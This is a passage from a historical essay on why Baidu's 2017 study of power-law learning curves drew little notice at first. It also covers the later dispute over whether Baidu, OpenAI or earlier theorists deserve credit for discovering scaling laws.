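The most enthusiastic early reader was Adrian Colyer, who summarized computer science papers on his blog, The Morning Paper. In March 2018 he called the study "really wonderful" and thought it could affect some companies' strategies. He had learned of it from Nathan Benaich, an investor who writes a newsletter on AI. KDnuggets, a website for data scientists, republished Colyer's summary in May.

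Colyer, who admired the paper, originally wrote that more data puts a model on "an exponential path of improvement", which suggests accelerating returns rather than the diminishing returns of a power law. Colyer corrected the sentence after a reader asked how the improvement could be exponential when the relation was a power law.

Hestness and Diamos promoted their work to engineers. Hestness spoke about it in September 2018 at a commercial AI conference in San Francisco, in a session listed under platforms and infrastructure. The next year, at Nvidia's developer conference, Diamos (2019) explained in *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* why deep learning "scales predictably with bigger datasets and faster computers". Both men came from computer engineering, so these were natural audiences. The researchers deciding what kind of language model to train next mostly went to other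 conferences.

A few of those researchers did read the paper. OpenAI's group cited it in 2018, and Rosenfeld and colleagues built on it in 2019. Wider recognition came later. Students presented it in Irina Rish's course on neural scaling laws in the winter of 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests in its literature review that the modern study of scaling laws began with the paper. Weng places it in her 2026 history between the theory of the early 1990s and OpenAI's laws. The main puzzle is why so few people picked it up in 2018 and 2019.

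### No conference

Hestness and colleagues posted the paper to a public preprint server on December 1, 2017. Its entry there lists a single version and no conference or journal. A conference would have let the researchers present the work to others in machine learning.

The lack of a conference publication can't have mattered very much, because Kaplan and colleagues also released their 2020 paper as a preprint, and it has 7,434 citations by one count. Baidu may have suffered more from the lack than OpenAI, which already had a large audience after GPT-2, but that is a guess.

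### A field that looked for new designs

According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for architectural changes that would advance the field. Ng's complaint in 2015 that academics disliked crediting data and computing power supports this. So does Sam Altman's description of OpenAI's early belief in scaling as "heretical" for its time, which TIME reported in 2024. Ng's comment is the better evidence because he made it at the time, whereas Altman was looking back on a success.

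The Baidu paper offered little encouragement to researchers who designed architectures. Hestness and colleagues had argued that better designs only lower the learning curve, and that finding one depends on luck. Few people could also check the claim. The experiments took fifty years of GPU time, or about 440,000 hours. Repeating them would have cost about $1.3 million at $3 an hour, roughly the price of renting a top GPU in late 2017.

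But a leading computer vision conference did accept a Google paper about scale from the same year. Sun and colleagues made a similar case for data, using 300 million images, and also set new records on standard image tests. Baidu's team had not tried to set records, and in translation they had left out the techniques that the best systems relied on, so a reader who judged papers by their best score would have found little in theirs.

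The timing was also unlucky. Google researchers had introduced the Transformer in June 2017, and it soon replaced recurrent networks in most language research. All of Baidu's language models were recurrent, so by 2019 a reader could reasonably have wondered whether the results still applied.

### Discouraging slopes

Baidu's announcement, which ETF Trends republished, presented the exponents as disappointing compared with theory: "Real models actually learn real-world data more slowly than suggested by theory." Anyone expecting −0.5 who saw −0.07 might well have concluded that more data was not worth collecting for language. Hestness and colleagues encouraged this reading somewhat by describing the potential gains from a steeper exponent as "immense", which directed attention to beating the power law rather than following it with more data.

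However, the loss of OpenAI's language models also fell slowly, with exponents of −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, and its researchers treated those numbers as good news. Part of the reason was that their trends covered a wider range. A 400-fold increase in data had lowered the loss of Baidu's word models by about a third. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends over more than seven orders of magnitude, and over that much compute an exponent of −0.050 lowers the loss by 55%.

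OpenAI's researchers had also seen what new abilities a lower loss could bring. GPT-2, released more than a year after the Baidu paper, could translate crudely after training only to predict text. Baidu's researchers had treated language modeling as one test among several. The slopes probably did discourage some readers, but mostly because those readers had little idea what another 10% reduction in loss would let a model do.

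### Nothing to build

The 2017 paper showed how to estimate how much data a company needed and how large its model should be. Most labs instead needed to know what to train with the computers they had. Hestness and colleagues wrote that their curves might help project compute requirements, but they gave no formula for doing so.

They had the ingredients for one. The best word model grew as m^0.69, where m is the amount of data. With a fixed number of passes through the data, compute therefore grows as m × m^0.69, or m^1.69. The loss falls as m^(−0.066), so in terms of compute C it falls as

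loss ∝ C^(−0.066/1.69) = C^(−0.039)

By this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 9%, compared with 11% under OpenAI's 2020 law. A reader in 2017 could have done the calculation in two lines. In their 2019 follow-up, the Baidu researchers worked out computing needs but expressed them as years of running time on a single chip. One pass through the data would take 84 years, which most readers would have seen as a reason to give up.

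Baidu also had no impressive model to show for the result. OpenAI published GPT-3 within months of its scaling laws, and anyone could see what the larger model could do. The university course, Epoch AI's review and the newspaper articles that drew attention to the Baidu paper all came after GPT-3. The lack of a model is the best-supported explanation for the early neglect, because no other explanation fits this timing as well. The timing isn't conclusive evidence, since researchers in any newly successful field go back to look for forerunners.

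### The end of the lab

Andrew Ng left Baidu in March 2017, nine months before the study appeared. What happened to his lab afterward is less clear, but 成 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone that Baidu merged it into the self-driving division and other units a few months later (*Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, roughly "What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?"). Wang Haifeng, who had led a rival AI group in the search division, then took over Ng's AI team.

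The lab can't have disappeared in 2017, though. The program for an O'Reilly conference in spring 2018 lists Diamos as leading systems research there. That September, Hestness still listed the lab as his employer and described its newest speech systems. Diamos was still at Baidu when he spoke at Nvidia's conference in 2019. The 2017 merger may have changed whom the researchers reported to, and the lab may have kept its name until people gradually left.

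The study may have drawn little notice partly because Ng left Baidu. He was one of the best-known teachers in the field and could have brought it a far larger audience than its authors could. The Baidu team was also breaking up by the time OpenAI's scaling laws made the subject fashionable, so its members were not well placed to remind people of their earlier work. Both explanations are conjecture, and Diamos mentions neither Ng nor the reorganization in his 2024 account of the study.

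### What Baidu did with the result

Baidu was best placed to act on the paper, since it had data, computers and the authors on its payroll. But the Silicon Valley lab that produced the learning curves did not control most of the data. According to 成, it could not get high-quality data from the search division, which had its own speech team under an engineer named Jia Lei. Jia's team narrowly beat the lab's in an internal test. Ng then reportedly complained to senior management about the rival team's data, and the company put that team under him. Jia left, but Baidu's products mostly stayed with the older speech system.

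This account needs some caution because 成 relies on unnamed insiders and, for the complaint, on company gossip. The article also places Amodei on the team that built the first Deep Speech, although he appears only in that paper's acknowledgements. According to Diamos's speaker biography at MWC Barcelona, billions of people used a speech and language model he had trained at Baidu, which is hard to reconcile with 成's account. Perhaps Baidu used the lab's models in some products and kept its old system in others.

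The datasets in the 2017 study are consistent with a shortage of company data. The translation, language and image experiments all used public datasets, and only the speech experiments used Baidu's own. But the team's procedure included comparing its results with published ones, and public data made that easier.

Baidu was willing to spend money on AI. In 2012 it bid against Google for the start-up of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, until the price reached $44 million. Zhang (2025), in a flattering profile of the company, notes that it unveiled its own AI chip in 2018 and its first Wenxin language model in 2019. That model had roughly 100 million parameters, while GPT-2, from the same year, had 1.5 billion. Baidu was investing in language models but was not yet trying to find out how much size alone would improve them.

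"The implications of that, we understood what they were," Diamos said of the group in the 2024 podcast, which Connected Social Media has transcribed. He said they had found "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", and that running it took an enormous amount of computation. He doesn't say whether anyone asked Baidu for that computation. Baidu may have considered a giant language model and decided against it, but neither Diamos nor 成 describes such a decision.

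Judging by the paper, the team's aims were more modest. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues proposed practical uses for engineers, but they did not propose training one very large language model to see what it could do. They sketched a giant word model in 2019, but only to plan hardware.

### The argument over credit

Amodei's fame did more than the 2017 paper to start the dispute. In November 2024 he told Lex Fridman about the pattern he had noticed at Baidu ten years earlier. Later that month, TIME published an article on whether AI progress was slowing. It opened by crediting Baidu researchers with showing in 2017 that improvements were mathematically predictable. It then said that OpenAI noticed the same trend in 2020 and "coined the term 'scaling laws'".

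Around the turn of the year, the South China Morning Post described a revived debate in AI circles over whether Baidu had laid the theoretical groundwork for large models before OpenAI. The article, which survives in an altered copy as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, cited Amodei's podcast remark as part of its evidence.

Diamos claims the most credit. His biography at MWC Barcelona says that at Baidu "he discovered Scaling Laws" and wrote the first paper on them two years before OpenAI.

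Chinese journalists returned to the story in 2026, when Amodei's company, Anthropic, was one of the most valuable in the world. In July, 成's article on the speech rivalry appeared, and 新智元 attacked OpenAI's original law as a mistake that had misled the industry. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, Huxiu published a profile of Amodei that described the Deep Speech 2 results as an early form of the scaling laws and credited him and OpenAI with naming them.

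Neither 成 nor Huxiu mentions the 2017 study. Both articles are about Amodei, who had left Baidu long before it appeared, so the renewed interest in Baidu's contribution has mostly overlooked the nine people behind the study, which was the broadest part of that contribution. Huxiu also reports that when a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether his time at Baidu had influenced his later positions, he said it had not. That exchange seems to have been about his hostility to Chinese technology companies. The same article says he traces his fascination with scaling to the year he spent with Ng's team.

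Much of the disagreement comes from using "discovered scaling laws" for several different achievements.

### Seeing the pattern first

If the discovery is that error falls as a power law of the data, others made it more than twenty years before Baidu. Amari and others had derived such curves by 1993, and that year Cortes and colleagues used one to forecast the error of a real digit recognizer. The term "scaling laws" is also older than TIME suggests. Müller and colleagues used it for their learning curves in the 1990s, before OpenAI made it popular.

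The theorists' claim to priority is also limited. Their networks were small, and they expected exponents between −0.5 and −2. Nobody could have used their formulas to predict that a large language model would improve with an exponent of −0.07. Baidu's work was empirical, not the theoretical groundwork that the South China Morning Post implied in its question, and its measurements contradicted existing theory.

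Baidu has a strong claim to credit within modern deep learning. Amodei and colleagues reported a power law for speech in December 2015, the same week OpenAI's founders announced their company. Amodei's memory of late 2014 adds little to the claim, because he says he measured nothing precisely at the time.

Diamos's biography is right about the two years, since the Baidu paper came out in December 2017 and OpenAI's in January 2020. Its phrase "he discovered" is harder to defend, because Diamos himself credits the first plot to Jesse Engel, and he was one of 34 authors in 2015 and one of nine in 2017. He can fairly say that he recognized the plot as important and put a large team to work on it for a year. He says they tried it on other applications and consulted experts in learning theory, but "absolutely could not break it".

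### Measuring it widely

Hestness and colleagues deserve credit for the first broad measurement of power-law learning curves, which is Baidu's clearest contribution. Earlier researchers had usually studied one task, or many small ones with simple learners. The Baidu team applied the same procedure to large neural networks in four fields, found power laws in each, and also measured how the best model size grows with the amount of data. A power law found only in speech might have been peculiar to speech, but finding power laws in images and translation as well gave people a reason to expect them elsewhere.

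TIME slightly overstated this result when it wrote that Baidu had shown the effect of "more data and computing power". The team varied data and model size but published no law for compute.

The magazine's phrase "noticing the same trend" also leaves out that OpenAI's researchers knew Baidu's work and cited it in both 2018 and 2020. Kaplan and colleagues didn't hide their predecessors, and it was mostly later writers who left earlier work out of the history.

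### Adding compute

OpenAI deserves the credit for the first law that researchers could use to allocate a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues linked loss to compute over a huge range and derived a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The two-line calculation from Baidu's exponents gives a similar slope, but it is easy to do in hindsight and assumes the division that OpenAI set out to find.

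Two other groups also deserve some of the credit. Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT released a joint formula for data and model size in 2019, months before OpenAI's paper, but press coverage of the dispute omits their work. DeepMind researchers corrected OpenAI's rule in 2022. According to 新智元, DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman said in July 2026 that the faulty rule had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of computing power on oversized models. If OpenAI gets credit for its law's influence, it also deserves some of the blame for that waste.

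### Betting on it

OpenAI made the first very large bet on scale in language. It committed at least half of its computing power to GPT-3 when nobody could be certain that such a large model would be worth the money. Altman has partly credited the company's success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling, according to TIME. OpenAI held that belief before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, since it had already built GPT-2 by then. But the laws let the company estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Forethought notes that both Amodei and Ilya Sutskever have said that discovering the laws led them to build ever larger models.

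Baidu's researchers cannot claim credit for this part, even if Diamos is right that they understood the implications. His biography describes the 2017 paper as "motivating LLMs" (large language models). At OpenAI it was one influence among several, along with Amodei's own memories of Baidu and the surprising abilities of GPT-2. Diamos was more generous in the podcast, where he credited Amodei with seeing what the result implied and said that OpenAI "just kept scaling it, so it kept getting smarter".
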